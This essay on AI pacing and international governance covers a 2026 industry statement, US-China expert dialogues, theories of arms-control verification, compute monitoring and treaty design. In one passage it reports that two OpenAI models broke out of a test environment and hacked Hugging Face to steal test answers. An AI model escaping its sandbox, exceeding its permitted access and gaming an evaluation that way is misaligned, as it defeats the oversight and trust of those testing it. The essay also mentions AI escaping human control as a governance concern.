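Employees have some influence too, because companies need their work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the program with other companies, so the protest changed Google's conduct much more than the government's. Advanced AI presents the same difficulty, because a researcher who resigns may leave the work to somebody less worried.

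Companies are also unusual in warning of a danger they are helping to create. Their warnings are credible because they know the technology and have commercial reasons to play down its risks, but they can also arouse suspicion. Vice President JD Vance said in September 2026 that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). A large company may welcome rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Leading companies had also promoted the national narrative in their 2025 advice to the US government.

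### The 2026 statement on pacing AI development

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about AI systems that could soon automate AI research. It warns that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control them, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed within a day, and the number later reached 1,386.

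The warning came from people who run the leading laboratories as well as from dissenters inside them. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

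Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the statement asked for the means to slow down later, such as ways to verify that every company was complying, but did not ask any company to slow down at the time. The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test.

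The statement fits awkwardly with the kind of appeal Sears studied, because it mentions a loss of control but not extinction, and calls for tools rather than immediate restraint. Individual signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Christian Ryan of Anthropic mixed the two narratives, calling an American-backed effort existential both for "the liberties of the free world" and for everyone's prosperity.

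The statement also gives Sears some support. People who controlled much of the technology asked a great power for help because, they said, each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the statement, says in *Import AI 467* that senior people from all the major Western laboratories signed it, but he names no Chinese company. He calls such statements an "essential prerequisite" for dealing with the problem.

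### What the companies and the government did next

On September 12 Amodei proposed that the industry cooperate to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Competition law complicated the plan. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers sued within a week, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would give customers less for their money. Amodei had foreseen this and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work.

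President Trump was less receptive. ABC News quoted him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" and that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 29 he promised not to limit AI development, and he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the results. Companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

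The accord left room for its measures to become law later, but it did not commit the companies to slow down. OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before, and Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". So a company can hold back without the government's agreement, even while the president describes AI as a race against China. How much this lowers the danger depends on what its competitors do in the meantime.

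The government can also overrule a company's initial decisions about its own models. Nolan reports that the Trump administration restricted several advanced models in the two months before the July statement. Export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. These restrictions fit McDonald's broader view of security, because officials can treat a technology as a security matter through licensing and release decisions without first persuading the public that it is an existential threat.

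A September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged AI laboratories to negotiate a shared pacing framework immediately, with independent parties checking compliance. It argued that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, but it described the framework as a way to supplement rather than replace state, federal and international measures.

### Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

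Chinese scientists have joined Western ones in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 and held a fourth meeting in Shanghai in 2025. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research.

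The organizers liken this work to the scientific cooperation of the Cold War, and Noema compares it with Pugwash. The scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai discussions, and the organizers report that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". Officials can praise a statement without changing policy, however. Evangelista's findings about the Soviet Union suggest that access to top officials could matter a great deal in China, where power is also centralized, but the scientists would need to persuade Washington as well.

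Other meetings bring in former officials and policy specialists. Diplomats call them Track II talks when the participants do not represent their governments, and Track 1.5 when officials also take part. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a participant, says the dialogue lets experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He says the US and Chinese governments do not trust each other but share an interest in avoiding an accidental conflict and in keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals.

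Tech Policy Press credits the Brookings–Tsinghua talks with helping to prepare the first official US–Chinese meeting on AI, in Geneva. This is evidence that the talks influenced the agenda, but not that they influenced policy. Ryan Hass, who also takes part in the talks, described the Biden administration's one attempt at official talks as "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. He has found that progress in the unofficial talks comes in sudden steps after meetings that seem to achieve nothing.

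The talks have covered different subjects. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a closed meeting in Thailand where the concerns included autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command. In spring 2026, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren described in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) how they traveled to China as researchers to discuss the loss of human control over AI. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported that a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing that August covered trade and political trust as well as AI. Only some of these conversations treat AI itself as a danger to humanity, while the others concern the harm that states or criminals could do with it.

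### Whether influence always depends on persuading a great power

Sears's premise is consistent with much of this history. Experts helped produce the ABM Treaty after persuading Washington and Moscow, while supporters of the 2017 nuclear ban did not persuade any nuclear-armed state or remove any weapons. On this view, scientists and smaller states matter only as advisers to the great powers, which make the decisions.

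That is close to a truism for treaties between great powers, because only governments can join them. But if two governments remain rivals and one changes its policy after its scientists learn a better argument, rivalry alone doesn't explain the change. Success depended partly on the argument and on who could deliver it. Sears could treat those scientists as one of the domestic groups in his theory, but he would then have to give weight to the foreign colleagues who supplied the argument.

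AI companies can withhold a model, improve its security or open it to outside testing without waiting for any great power to accept that AI threatens humanity. These steps may reduce the danger while only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, but they become less effective as others catch up. An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Governments can also encourage or forbid cooperation between companies, or order them to work faster.

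Great powers may therefore be necessary for a lasting worldwide limit on AI but not for every useful measure before it. A long slowdown that American and Chinese companies arranged and verified by themselves would be evidence against even this narrower premise. The companies have had trouble with much smaller steps. *AISN #82* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

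## Realist explanations from power, military value and verification

A lasting worldwide limit on AI would probably need the consent of the great powers, and Sears explains their consent or refusal mainly by which narrative prevails. Realist scholars of international relations instead explain what states do by their power and their need to survive without a world government to protect them. A realist could argue that leaders talk about national security because a rival might gain an advantage, and that they would have made the same decisions whatever words they used. Stalin, for example, had reason to want an atomic bomb once the United States had one, however anyone described the weapon.

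Two readers made versions of this objection in comments on Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner*. Stephen Clare wrote in July 2024 that Futerman presented a choice between narratives "without considering incentives". He cited Aschenbrenner's argument that a treaty on superintelligence would be unstable because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage. Two weeks later, Charlie Harrison questioned Futerman's claim that the social construction of a security issue is "decisive", as he thought military and economic incentives "could be as (or more) influential" than rhetoric.

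Futerman answered Clare partly by appealing to defensive realism, which holds that states want enough security to survive rather than as much power as possible. Such states might reach a stable agreement. His essay had similarly suggested that two countries unsure of winning the race might both forgo superintelligence. But an agreement produced by these incentives would not require the humanity narrative to prevail.

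### Power and military value

The simplest realist explanation is that states give up only the weapons they don't much want. Trager (2022) writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He thinks low military value made it easier to ban chemical and biological weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, look more useful. After eight years of talks about them, governments barely agreed in 2021 to ten more days of discussion.

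Military value cannot fully explain why states fail to limit weapons, because they also fail to do so when limits would benefit both sides. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares this puzzle to that of why wars happen. Two rivals could often agree to the same balance of power that an arms race would produce, and save the cost of the race.

Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why states fail to agree on arms control. Coe and Vaynman consider it incomplete because it does not explain why states so often refuse inspections that could prove their compliance. They do not mention Sears in their own explanation, and applying it to his theory is an inference made in this report.

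### The inspection trade-off

Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that monitoring under any agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

The following example is this report's own and is purely illustrative. Suppose that, compared with complying, a state gains g if it cheats undetected and loses c if it is caught. If the probability of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is (1 − p)g − pc, so cheating stops being worthwhile once p reaches g/(g + c). Suppose also that states will accept inspections only up to a certain detection rate, because more intrusive ones would expose their secrets.

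| Gain from undetected cheating (g) | Cost of being caught (c) | Detection needed | Detection states tolerate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 60% | No deal holds |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 60% | A deal is possible |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 60% | A deal is just possible |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 80% | A deal is possible |

Negotiators can rescue a failed deal by limiting something less valuable, threatening a heavier punishment, or designing inspections that reveal fewer secrets.

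Coe and Vaynman's own model runs over many rounds, in each of which a state can secretly invest in weapons. The state complies with an agreement that has no inspections if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and G is the value of the new weapons compared with being punished. The left side is what the state risks losing. S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which the other side can use to reward compliance. A cheater loses that reward if its weapons program succeeds and becomes visible, or if it has not yet succeeded but the other side detects it, which happens with probability τ. δ is the weight states give to the future. Inspections raise τ, but an agreement that includes them must also leave the inspecting side better off complying than using what it has learned to attack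 or build up its own arms.

In the model, states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. However tempting it was to cheat, they could make detection likely enough to deter it. The obstacle to a deal is the other information inspectors might gather.

The treaties between the world wars fit this account. The great powers limited large warships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the shipyard. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which a country could expand quickly by calling up conscripts or converting civilian aircraft factories. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in defeated Germany. But British leaders feared that inspections would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would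 then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

The trade-off had worse consequences in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though he planned to restart them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

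Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different settings, which account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This is good evidence that the trade-off often matters. But they chose those settings to test their own theory and did not compare it with a theory about appeals to humanity.

### Civilian and military uses

How much inspectors need to see depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines twenty-four military technologies, almost all of which also have civilian uses. It assesses how easily an observer can tell the military use of each technology from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when the military use is hard to distinguish, and they can discover more secrets when the technology has many uses.

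| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970. | States rely on spying or tightly restricted inspections. Example: warships. |
| **Military use is hard to recognize** | States need intrusive inspections but can often accept them. Example: nuclear technology. | A "dead zone" in which agreements almost always fail. Examples: cyber weapons, drones. |

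Weapons that attack satellites entered the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. By then, both superpowers relied on satellites for many purposes. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

The US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons were already stalling in June 1979, when the two governments signed SALT II, their second agreement to limit long-range missiles. Great-power rivalry was equally strong in both negotiations, so it cannot by itself explain why only one succeeded. A defender of Sears could reply that people feared nuclear war much more than an attack on satellites, so the narrative of a threat to all humanity may have been stronger in the missile talks.

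Realist explanations can be adjusted after the event too. Coe and Vaynman attribute the first SALT agreement to better spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe instead emphasize that the missiles had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like civilian space rockets. They write that the improvement in American intelligence estimates had little to do with better satellites. Jane Vaynman co-wrote both studies. Both explanations concern verification, but they would lead to different predictions about a new technology.

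### Nuclear nonproliferation

The 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is the clearest case of rivals cooperating because both gained from denying a weapon to other countries. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs. The superpowers were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War at the time, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and Moscow particularly feared a West German one. Some scholars cited by Vaynman and Volpe describe the treaty as collusion between the superpowers. Others point out that countries without the bomb won concessions in return for joining.

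Nuclear verification was difficult because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. In 1968 the US State Department concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programs would also be closest to a nuclear weapon. American officials had expected since 1955 that inspectors would need "complete access to plants and full operational knowledge".

States accepted intrusive nuclear inspections, and Vaynman and Volpe attribute this largely to how isolated nuclear technology is from other military technology. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks, aircraft or ships. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no military risk beyond the nuclear program. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by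 showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

The superpowers faced an even milder trade-off because the treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. Neither had to open its weapons plants to the other.

Realism explains the nuclear part of Sears's record well. International control of atomic energy, nonproliferation and the later campaign for prohibition all concerned the same weapon and the same danger to humanity. The great powers accepted only nonproliferation, which let them keep their arsenals. The dissertation abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* calls great-power consensus or rivalry the "central dynamic" behind success and failure. But if the powers agreed on nonproliferation because it protected their advantage, the underlying cause of the treaty was their interests, which produced the consensus.

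Leaders may also have believed that the spread of nuclear weapons endangered everyone. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and military advantage. A treaty that benefits the strongest states therefore does not prove that they cared only about their own advantage.

The United States and China could try something similar with AI by developing the most powerful systems themselves and keeping them from everyone else. Trager recommends this approach for autonomous weapons. A few countries would be allowed to have them and would therefore want to stop their spread, while countries that went without would receive security guarantees. A similar agreement on advanced AI might keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, but it would do much less to prevent an American or Chinese system from escaping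 human control. The nonproliferation treaty had the same weakness, since the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s.

### Verifying an agreement on AI

Vaynman and Volpe predicted in 2023 that efforts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code, and governments will not want to reveal code they use throughout their armed forces and economies. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess. They admit that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done, which would be little use if the damage were catastrophic.

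More recent work is more hopeful, mainly because it proposes monitoring chips rather than code. Training the most advanced AI takes large numbers of specialized chips, and according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. The chips also sit in data centers that use a great deal of electricity. In these respects, data centers are more like nuclear plants than software.

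In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread training across many small data centers and that militaries would use AI for secret work. To verify the rules, states would install special hardware in data centers and build a facility, checked by both sides, that could test claims about the computations without revealing their content. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected verification to remain limited even after five years.

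Vaynman and Volpe may therefore be right about weapons but too pessimistic about the training of large models. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system for rival states that could be added quickly to existing data centers, which might make verification possible sooner.

Hidden data centers are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips, and finding facilities a country has concealed. If dangerous AI comes to need far fewer chips, they expect the first two tasks to remain feasible but not the third, because a small data center looks like an ordinary building. They report that the research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate facilities housing only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it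 was looking only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 leading chips, but may miss smaller ones.

An agreement that states can verify when they sign it may become unverifiable as training grows more efficient. Even perfect monitoring of chips would not show that an AI system was safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a substitute for direct limits on danger, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define direct limits.

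The inspection trade-off also applies to data centers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the same chips may serve commercial products, scientific research and intelligence agencies. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better technology does not necessarily ease this trade-off, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argued about arms control in general. AI that analyzes inspection records can detect more cheating, but it can also extract more secrets.

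Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government worried about espionage restricts what inspectors can see, opponents of the agreement cite the resulting uncertainty to demand more access, and that demand makes the government worry more. He recommends designing monitoring so that the inspected country can check exactly what information leaves its data centers. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

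Verification also cannot give two governments a reason to want an agreement. Daley considers a modest deal in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs so that neither could surprise the other. Both might accept the deal if they expected the lead to keep passing between them. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

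These obstacles weaken the claim that the choice of narrative decides the outcome. Two governments could accept that AI endangers humanity and still fail to reach an agreement because neither could safely prove its compliance.

### How to separate framing from incentives

Realism and the rivalry thesis overlap considerably. Inspections are dangerous mainly because a rival might exploit what they reveal, so the inspection trade-off is one way rivalry prevents restraint. The two differ on whether the national narrative has any effect beyond that of the rivalry itself.

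Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape world politics, reply that leaders must interpret their interests before they can act on them. The United States long tolerated British nuclear weapons but feared Soviet ones, although both could destroy American cities. In the worked example, a government has to estimate g and c and decide how much exposure it can tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about acceptable risk.

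Coe and Vaynman's cases contain evidence for this reply. The Soviet Union rejected inspections of its intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s but accepted them in the 1987 treaty, partly for practical reasons. American negotiators narrowed their demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere" and proposed a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment that did this by measuring neutrons, and notes that nothing comparable exists for AI systems. But the Soviet leadership also reinterpreted its interests, deciding that its generals opposed inspections mostly to hide incompetence.

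In Coe and Vaynman's account, Soviet leaders changed their minds about how much inspections would harm their military. This shows that interpretation matters, but it gives little support to the humanity narrative, because their judgment was about national security.

Fear of AI could change the estimates more directly. A leader who believes that superintelligence would probably escape everyone's control has less to gain from building it secretly, so g falls and weaker inspections would be enough. Aschenbrenner, in the passage that Clare quoted, expects the opposite. He argues that governments impressed enough by AI to fear it would also realize that it could determine which of them dominates the world, and this would raise g. His argument is plausible if leaders expect to control what they build, but much weaker otherwise.

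Researchers could look for three kinds of evidence to separate framing from incentives:

- A change in beliefs while military conditions stay the same. If leaders became convinced that AI threatened everyone and then offered better terms, before inspections had improved or the balance of power had shifted, framing would have had an effect of its own.
- A change in verification while beliefs stay the same. If two governments accepted limits as soon as inspections became safe, without changing their view of the danger, incentives would be the better explanation. If they still refused, verification was not the main obstacle.
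- Private records. Coe and Vaynman used British cabinet papers and recordings of Saddam's meetings to show that leaders feared what inspectors would learn. Similar records on AI might show whether officials worry more about espionage, about losing a race or about losing control of the technology.

The missile negotiations of the 1980s cannot show whether the change in inspections or the change in Soviet leadership led to agreement, because both happened between the failed round and the successful one. AI may offer a better test if engineers show that a monitoring system works and reveals very few secrets. Researchers could then record what American and Chinese leaders believe about the danger of AI before the two governments decide whether to use the system.

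## Institutionalist explanations from collective action, lock-in and time

Governments that do not fear each other also fail to deal with common dangers, although realists explain failed agreements by the harm that rivals could do to one another. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. The United States never ratified it and Canada later withdrew, neither out of fear of attack.

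Institutionalist scholars of international relations hold that self-interested states can often cooperate when treaties and international organizations provide reliable information, divide the burden and deter states from breaking promises. Where such institutions are missing or weak, cooperation can fail even between friendly states.

### How cooperation fails without hostility

The most familiar obstacle is free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. Suppose ten friendly countries share a danger, and each can spend 10 on reducing it. Each contribution produces benefits worth 30, which all ten share equally. A country that contributes alone spends 10 and gets back 3. If all ten contribute, each spends 10 and receives 30, for a gain of 20. But any one of them would do better by letting the other nine pay, because it would receive 27 and spend nothing. If every government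 reasons this way, none contributes, even though the countries are friendly. Social scientists call this a collective action problem.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Governments that disagree about the size of a danger also disagree about how much to spend on it, and a government that does not want to pay can cite the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

AI development has a similar structure. A company or country that builds a more powerful system keeps much of the profit but shares the risk of catastrophe with everyone. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so an American government that counted only its own citizens' lives would ignore about 96 percent of the deaths in a disaster that killed everyone, but it would still have a very strong reason to prevent one. Because only a few countries can build the most advanced AI, each has less opportunity to leave prevention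 to others than it does in climate policy.

### Ozone protection and climate change

Governments negotiated the main ozone treaty and the first climate treaty with binding targets only ten years apart. The climate treaty went worse, even though the Cold War had ended in between. If great-power rivalry were the main obstacle, the climate treaty should have gone better.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A 1985 convention committed its members to research but not to cuts in CFCs. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 the members agreed to a complete phase-out. The negotiators also let the Soviet Union finish factories that were already in its five-year plan.

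| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. | Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, although solar power and batteries have become much cheaper. |
| Trade measures | Members may not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. | The climate treaties contain no comparable penalty. |
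| Funding | A fund agreed in 1990 pays poorer countries' extra costs of switching. | Rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020 and reached that sum two years late. |
| Adjustable rules | A two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list, and the decision binds every member. | Members never agreed on voting rules, so decisions need consensus. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target. |

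The trade rule discouraged free-riding, because a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. The fund gave poorer countries a reason to join, and China and India joined soon after it was created. Majority voting let members respond to new evidence without negotiating another treaty.

But ozone was also an easier problem. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country made the same cuts. In the ten-country example, this is like one country spending 10 and getting back more than 400 while the others do nothing. So the treaty's design explains only part of its success, and it probably mattered most for countries with less to gain.

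Climate policy offered governments no such bargain. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The countries without targets under the Kyoto Protocol included Mexico and South Korea, which were American partners, so a defender of Sears could not easily attribute the vote to the national narrative. Reluctance to pay more than a trading partner is different from fear of an enemy, and counting it as rivalry would make the thesis cover almost any selfish policy.

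An AI treaty could copy some of the ozone treaty's design. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders, help poorer countries use safe systems, and tighten limits by majority vote as evidence accumulated. Finding substitutes would be harder than it was for CFCs, which other chemicals could replace in refrigerators, because the abilities that make an AI system valuable may also make it dangerous.

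### Rules that come too early or too late

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) argues that states regulate new technologies weakly because they cannot agree, and mature ones weakly because they can no longer easily change course. He builds on David Collingridge's 1980 "dilemma of control", the idea that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about the harm it will do.

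When a technology is new, governments are unsure what effects it will have, whether engineers can make it practical and whether anyone will profit from it, so they differ in how much they expect to lose under a rule. A few countries also hold most of the laboratories, patents and expertise. Those countries expect most of the benefits and want light rules, while countries without the technology worry about harm from abroad or want a share of the gains. The usual result is a declaration or voluntary guidelines.

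Both obstacles shrink as evidence accumulates and the technology spreads, but by then industries, laws and habits have formed around it. The early guidelines add to this lock-in because negotiators build later treaties on them. In Rabitz's account, rules therefore become more binding over time while their content barely changes.

Synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, illustrates the early stage. A few industrialized countries and China dominate the research. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, but governments have agreed on almost no international standards for assessing the technology's risks. The United States has opposed rules that would burden its companies or weaken their intellectual property. Countries with little research of their own want access to the technology or protection from it.

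Nuclear power illustrates the later stage. By 2024, reactors were operating in 32 countries, and governments knew far more about accidents, waste and costs than they had in the 1950s. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, they adopted conventions on reporting accidents and helping the victims, followed by a 1994 convention on safety standards. But these treaties mostly made existing voluntary practices legally binding. The 1994 convention has weak rules on reporting and review and vague provisions on closing unsafe reactors. Even Chernobyl did not produce a sharper break, which Rabitz considers strong evidence of lock-in.

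The two cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. Blaming lock-in for weak safety rules requires showing that states would otherwise have accepted stronger ones. Governments might have refused foreign oversight of their reactors anyway, to protect their sovereignty or their secrets. Rabitz's earlier study, *Institutional Drift in International Biotechnology Regulation* (2019), examined why biotechnology rules failed to keep up with the science. He found that knowledge explained the failure best, followed by interests, and that institutional factors mattered little, which fits his account of early failure better than his account of late failure.

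Ozone protection doesn't fit easily with Rabitz's argument about lock-in. By 1987 companies had been selling CFCs for more than fifty years, yet governments went from agreeing on research to agreeing on a complete phase-out in five. Rabitz allows for differences among technologies, and the availability of substitutes probably explains this case. Lock-in is weaker when people can keep using refrigeration and replace only the chemical.

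For AI, Rabitz points to deep uncertainty about risks and benefits, and to the concentration of research in a few places. He assumes that uncertainty falls as a technology matures. AI may not follow that pattern, because each generation of systems can have abilities the previous one lacked. Businesses and armies could come to depend on AI while experts still disagree about whether it might escape human control. Governments would then face the early and late obstacles at the same time.

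The concentration of research could also help. The United States and China both have advanced AI, so on this theory they should find it easier to agree with each other than with countries that have none, as the superpowers did over nuclear proliferation. Rabitz notes that states with different preferences can sometimes trade concessions on unrelated issues. For example, countries without advanced AI might accept limits on building it in return for better trade terms.

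### Early disagreement about the bomb

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, adds lock-in to Sears's theory. Its author appears to be Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations at the University of Nottingham and had made several of its arguments before. The article is about why states adopt a technology that endangers humanity and then find it so hard to give up.

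Sears emphasized the rivalry that kept the great powers from agreeing. The article puts more weight on early doubts, which Truman partly shared, about whether the atomic bomb threatened humanity. By the time those doubts had faded, alliances and military strategies depended on the weapon, which is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma.

If leaders reject an appeal because they fear a rival, better evidence about the technology may not help much. But if they reject it because they doubt the danger, evidence could change their minds, provided it arrives before lock-in. If doubt is the obstacle for AI, early research on loss of control would be more valuable than the rivalry thesis implies.

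Doubt and rivalry are hard to separate, though. A leader who wants a weapon against an enemy has a motive to believe the weapon is manageable. To show that doubt was an independent cause, historians would need evidence that leaders doubted the danger before they saw each other as enemies, or that leaders with no rival to fear doubted it just as much.

### The neglect of rare disasters

The article's other main argument is that governments pay too little attention to rare but enormous disasters, a pattern it calls the "tragedy of the uncommons". A small annual risk adds up to a large one over many years. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

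| Period | Chance of at least one nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 4 years (one American presidential term) | about 4% |
| 25 years (roughly a generation) | about 22% |
| 100 years | about 63% |
| 300 years | about 95% |

A president who postpones the problem therefore has a 96 percent chance of finishing a four-year term without a nuclear war. If successive presidents keep postponing it for a century, a war is more likely than not.

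Nobody knows the annual probability of nuclear war, but Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, thinks it is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At one in a million, the risk over a century would be only 0.01 percent. Rendall argues that nuclear war is nearly certain eventually if nothing changes. That is true at either rate, but at the lower rate humanity would probably have hundreds of thousands of years to change something. He also suggests that political or technological change could end the danger before a war happens.

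He offers several reasons for the neglect. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and few people now alive remember Hiroshima. They also respond weakly to large numbers. In one experiment, participants judged a war that killed eight times as many people as another to be only twice as large. Selfishness may contribute too. Nuclear deterrence is what the philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls a "front-loaded" good, because its benefits go to the people who have the weapons now, while later generations bear most of the expected harm.

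The surveys that Rendall cites suggest that people neglect the threat of nuclear war more because they put it off than because they are unaware of it. In 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50 percent. In a 1980s study at the University of New Hampshire, 44 percent of students thought a nuclear war before 2000 was at least as likely as not, but only 12 percent were at all involved in issues directly related to the arms race. When researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment and inflation were already problems.

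People also put off problems they think they cannot solve. Americans and Russians have tended to consider joint nuclear disarmament desirable but unrealistic, and Rendall says a key reason is their belief that other countries stand in the way. Rivalry can therefore lead people to neglect a problem by making it look hopeless.

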